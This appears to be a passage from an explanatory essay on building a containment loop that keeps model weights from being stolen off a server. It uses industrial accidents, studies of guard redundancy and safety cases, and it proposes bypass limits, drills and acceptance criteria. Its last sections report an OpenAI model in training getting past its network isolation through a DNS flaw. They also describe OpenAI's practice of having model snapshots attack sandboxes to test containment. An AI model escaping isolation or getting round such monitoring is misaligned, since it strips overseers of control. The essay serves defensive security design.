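The gauge and the switch were fairly independent as layers of protection, and no shared part explains both failures. But both depended on an organisation that tolerated broken equipment. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) notes that staff had given up logging the regular faults and that tanks had operated for months without working high-level switches. A dependency table with columns only for power, clocks and networks would not have included this.

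IChemE also reports that the switch passed its maintenance tests, but operating staff said it didn't work. That undermines the interval formula, which assumes that a module works after it passes a test. If one test in 100 leaves the module disabled, the average probability of failure rises by about 0.01, which is 27 times the 0.00037 calculated for monthly testing. Testing more often can't reduce this added probability. After each test, a second person should therefore send one dummy transfer through the module in its normal setting, with every cover, lock and cable back in place.

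An unnamed expert told Process Engineering, for its article *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls*, that companies perhaps tested such alarms no more than once a year, though this is weak evidence. *Buncefield response*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, records that five companies were convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs.

### False trips and bypasses

People learn to work around a faulty alarm. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, often paused treatment with a cryptic message, and the operator could resume by pressing a single key. In Leveson and Turner's account, one therapist reported that on some days the machine had around 40 malfunctions of one kind, which were usually harmless. When the machine paused after the first overdose in Tyler, Texas, the operator took it for the usual nuisance and pressed the key to resume treatment.

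The operator reacted reasonably given what she had seen before, and staff at the example server will too. If the detector trips falsely once a week and a real theft happens once in ten years, only one alarm in 521 is real. Someone who dismisses every alarm within seconds will be right 520 times and get more work done than a careful colleague, but will fail to stop the real theft.

Reducing false trips will change those odds, whereas telling staff to be more careful won't. In the meantime, staff will sometimes need a legitimate bypass, for instance to move a large file when the delay has broken, and it is better to design one than to let them improvise. A sensible bypass applies to one module at a time, lights a lamp that everyone can see, and ends automatically after an hour. While it is active, another restriction should tighten, perhaps by allowing only one destination.

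The operators should also add up the hours each module spends bypassed. Twenty hours in a year make a module unavailable 0.23 per cent of the time, six times the unavailability caused by undetected faults when the module is tested monthly. If the total keeps growing, the module is too awkward for the work, and the staff are gradually taking it out of use.

### Can more guards mean less security?

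Adding people is the usual response to doubts like these. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that more guards at nuclear sites might produce less security. He gave three reasons:

- *Common-mode error.* A new guard may be the thief's accomplice. If each guard has a 1 per cent chance of being one, ten guards include at least one accomplice with a probability of 10 per cent, and twenty with a probability of 18 per cent.
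- *Social shirking.* Each guard assumes that another will deal with the problem.
- *Overcompensation.* Managers who feel safer take more risks.

Even moderate shirking can cancel the benefit of a second reviewer. One person who reviews alarms alone might catch 80 per cent of real thefts. If a second reviewer joins and each now catches only 55 per cent, the two together still catch about 80 per cent. If each catches 50 per cent, together they catch 75 per cent, which is less than the first reviewer caught alone.

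The design writer Don Norman supported the argument in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, added other ways that more guards could reduce security, such as guards no longer feeling like valued members of a team. He cited interviews suggesting that some American nuclear plants had seen such effects after 2001. But Bunn's conclusion is milder than Sagan's title. He concluded that the number of guards needs careful thought, but that the arguments don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding more.

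*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards. The results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, including the one about common-mode error. A simulation can show that an effect follows from its assumptions, but not how strong the effect is at a real site.

Bunn seems right. The mechanisms are plausible, and how much they matter depends on what the extra person is allowed to do. Someone who can only close the link adds little risk as an accomplice, because the worst they can do is stop the service, but someone with access to the rack can carry out the disks. Operators can measure shirking fairly easily by slipping dummy thefts into the alarms and comparing how many one reviewer catches with how many two catch. If two catch no more than one, making one person responsible for each alarm is cheaper and probably better.

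### The written case for acceptance

Somebody eventually has to decide whether the loop may guard real weights. Other dangerous industries base such decisions on a *safety case*, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines as an organised, evidence-based argument that a particular way of deploying a system is safe enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who come from the safety-assurance field, want to rethink the foundations of such cases for AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and their definition also ties the argument to a given context. So a case written for 1 TB of weights can't be reused for a 100 GB model, which would leave through the same capped link in under three hours.

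For each claim, the case should give the evidence, the assumptions, and the findings that would withdraw approval. The last part is easy to omit, and hard to agree on once a costly server is already running. An early version for the example loop might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Approval ends if |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10 MB/s leaves the server over time | Measurements after quiet periods and restarts | The link is the only way out | Anyone finds another path |
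| The link closes within eight hours of a theft starting | Unannounced drills, including weekends | The detector receives all traffic | One drill takes longer |
| No large file leaves without approval | Forged, altered and replayed approvals all fail | Key-holders see a true description | A release has no matching approval |
| The server can't change the list of destinations | Proof of the circuit; inspection of the chip | Nobody reaches the rack unseen | The chip differs from the approved one |

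A reviewer should reject this case even if every claim in it is true. A compressed copy of the weights can still leave well within eight hours, so the claims don't show that nobody can steal a useful copy, which is what the owner cares about. The loop needs either a much faster response or the second token bucket.

Twelve successful monthly drills in a row also show only, at 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than 22 per cent. Showing that it is below 1 per cent with the same confidence would take 299 drills without a failure. The case should state the 22 per cent figure and rely on the cap for the rest.

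### What OpenAI says containment must show

On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI model in training got past its network isolation through a flaw in how DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, was configured. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家. The flaw is an example of the finding in the table's first row, an unlisted way out.

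Eight days later, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a goal, because it doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

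According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should repeatedly attack their own sandboxes, research infrastructure and network perimeter, using snapshots of the model in training as the attackers. They should also attack every service the model can reach, such as a cache of web pages, and store records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. These attacks are close to testing each module and then the whole loop, but the model is a far more capable tester than a script that copies a dummy file.

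IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that the affected run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. This works like a heartbeat check, with staff supplying the signal. Several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later use of the model by employees or customers. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi calls them a good list to aim for but doubts that following them all would be a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the vetoes. He also wants an attempted violation to count as an incident even when a safeguard prevents it. The Therac-20 is a strong argument for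 that rule, because its interlocks prevented harm and nobody investigated what they had blocked.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to its next stage. Teams of its strongest models now continuously try to reach the internet from inside the training systems, escape their boundaries, or contact agents they should be isolated from. OpenAI also concluded that it should not rely on sandboxing alone. These are the company's own statements about its safeguards, most of which are software. Its staff make the decisions, which a committee of its foundation's board may oversee.

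In December, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed that every developer demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to cross a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that they did not say how anyone would enforce this. The example server's owner can still adopt the rule by letting approval lapse whenever the server gets a more capable model, since the earlier drills tested the loop against a weaker attacker.
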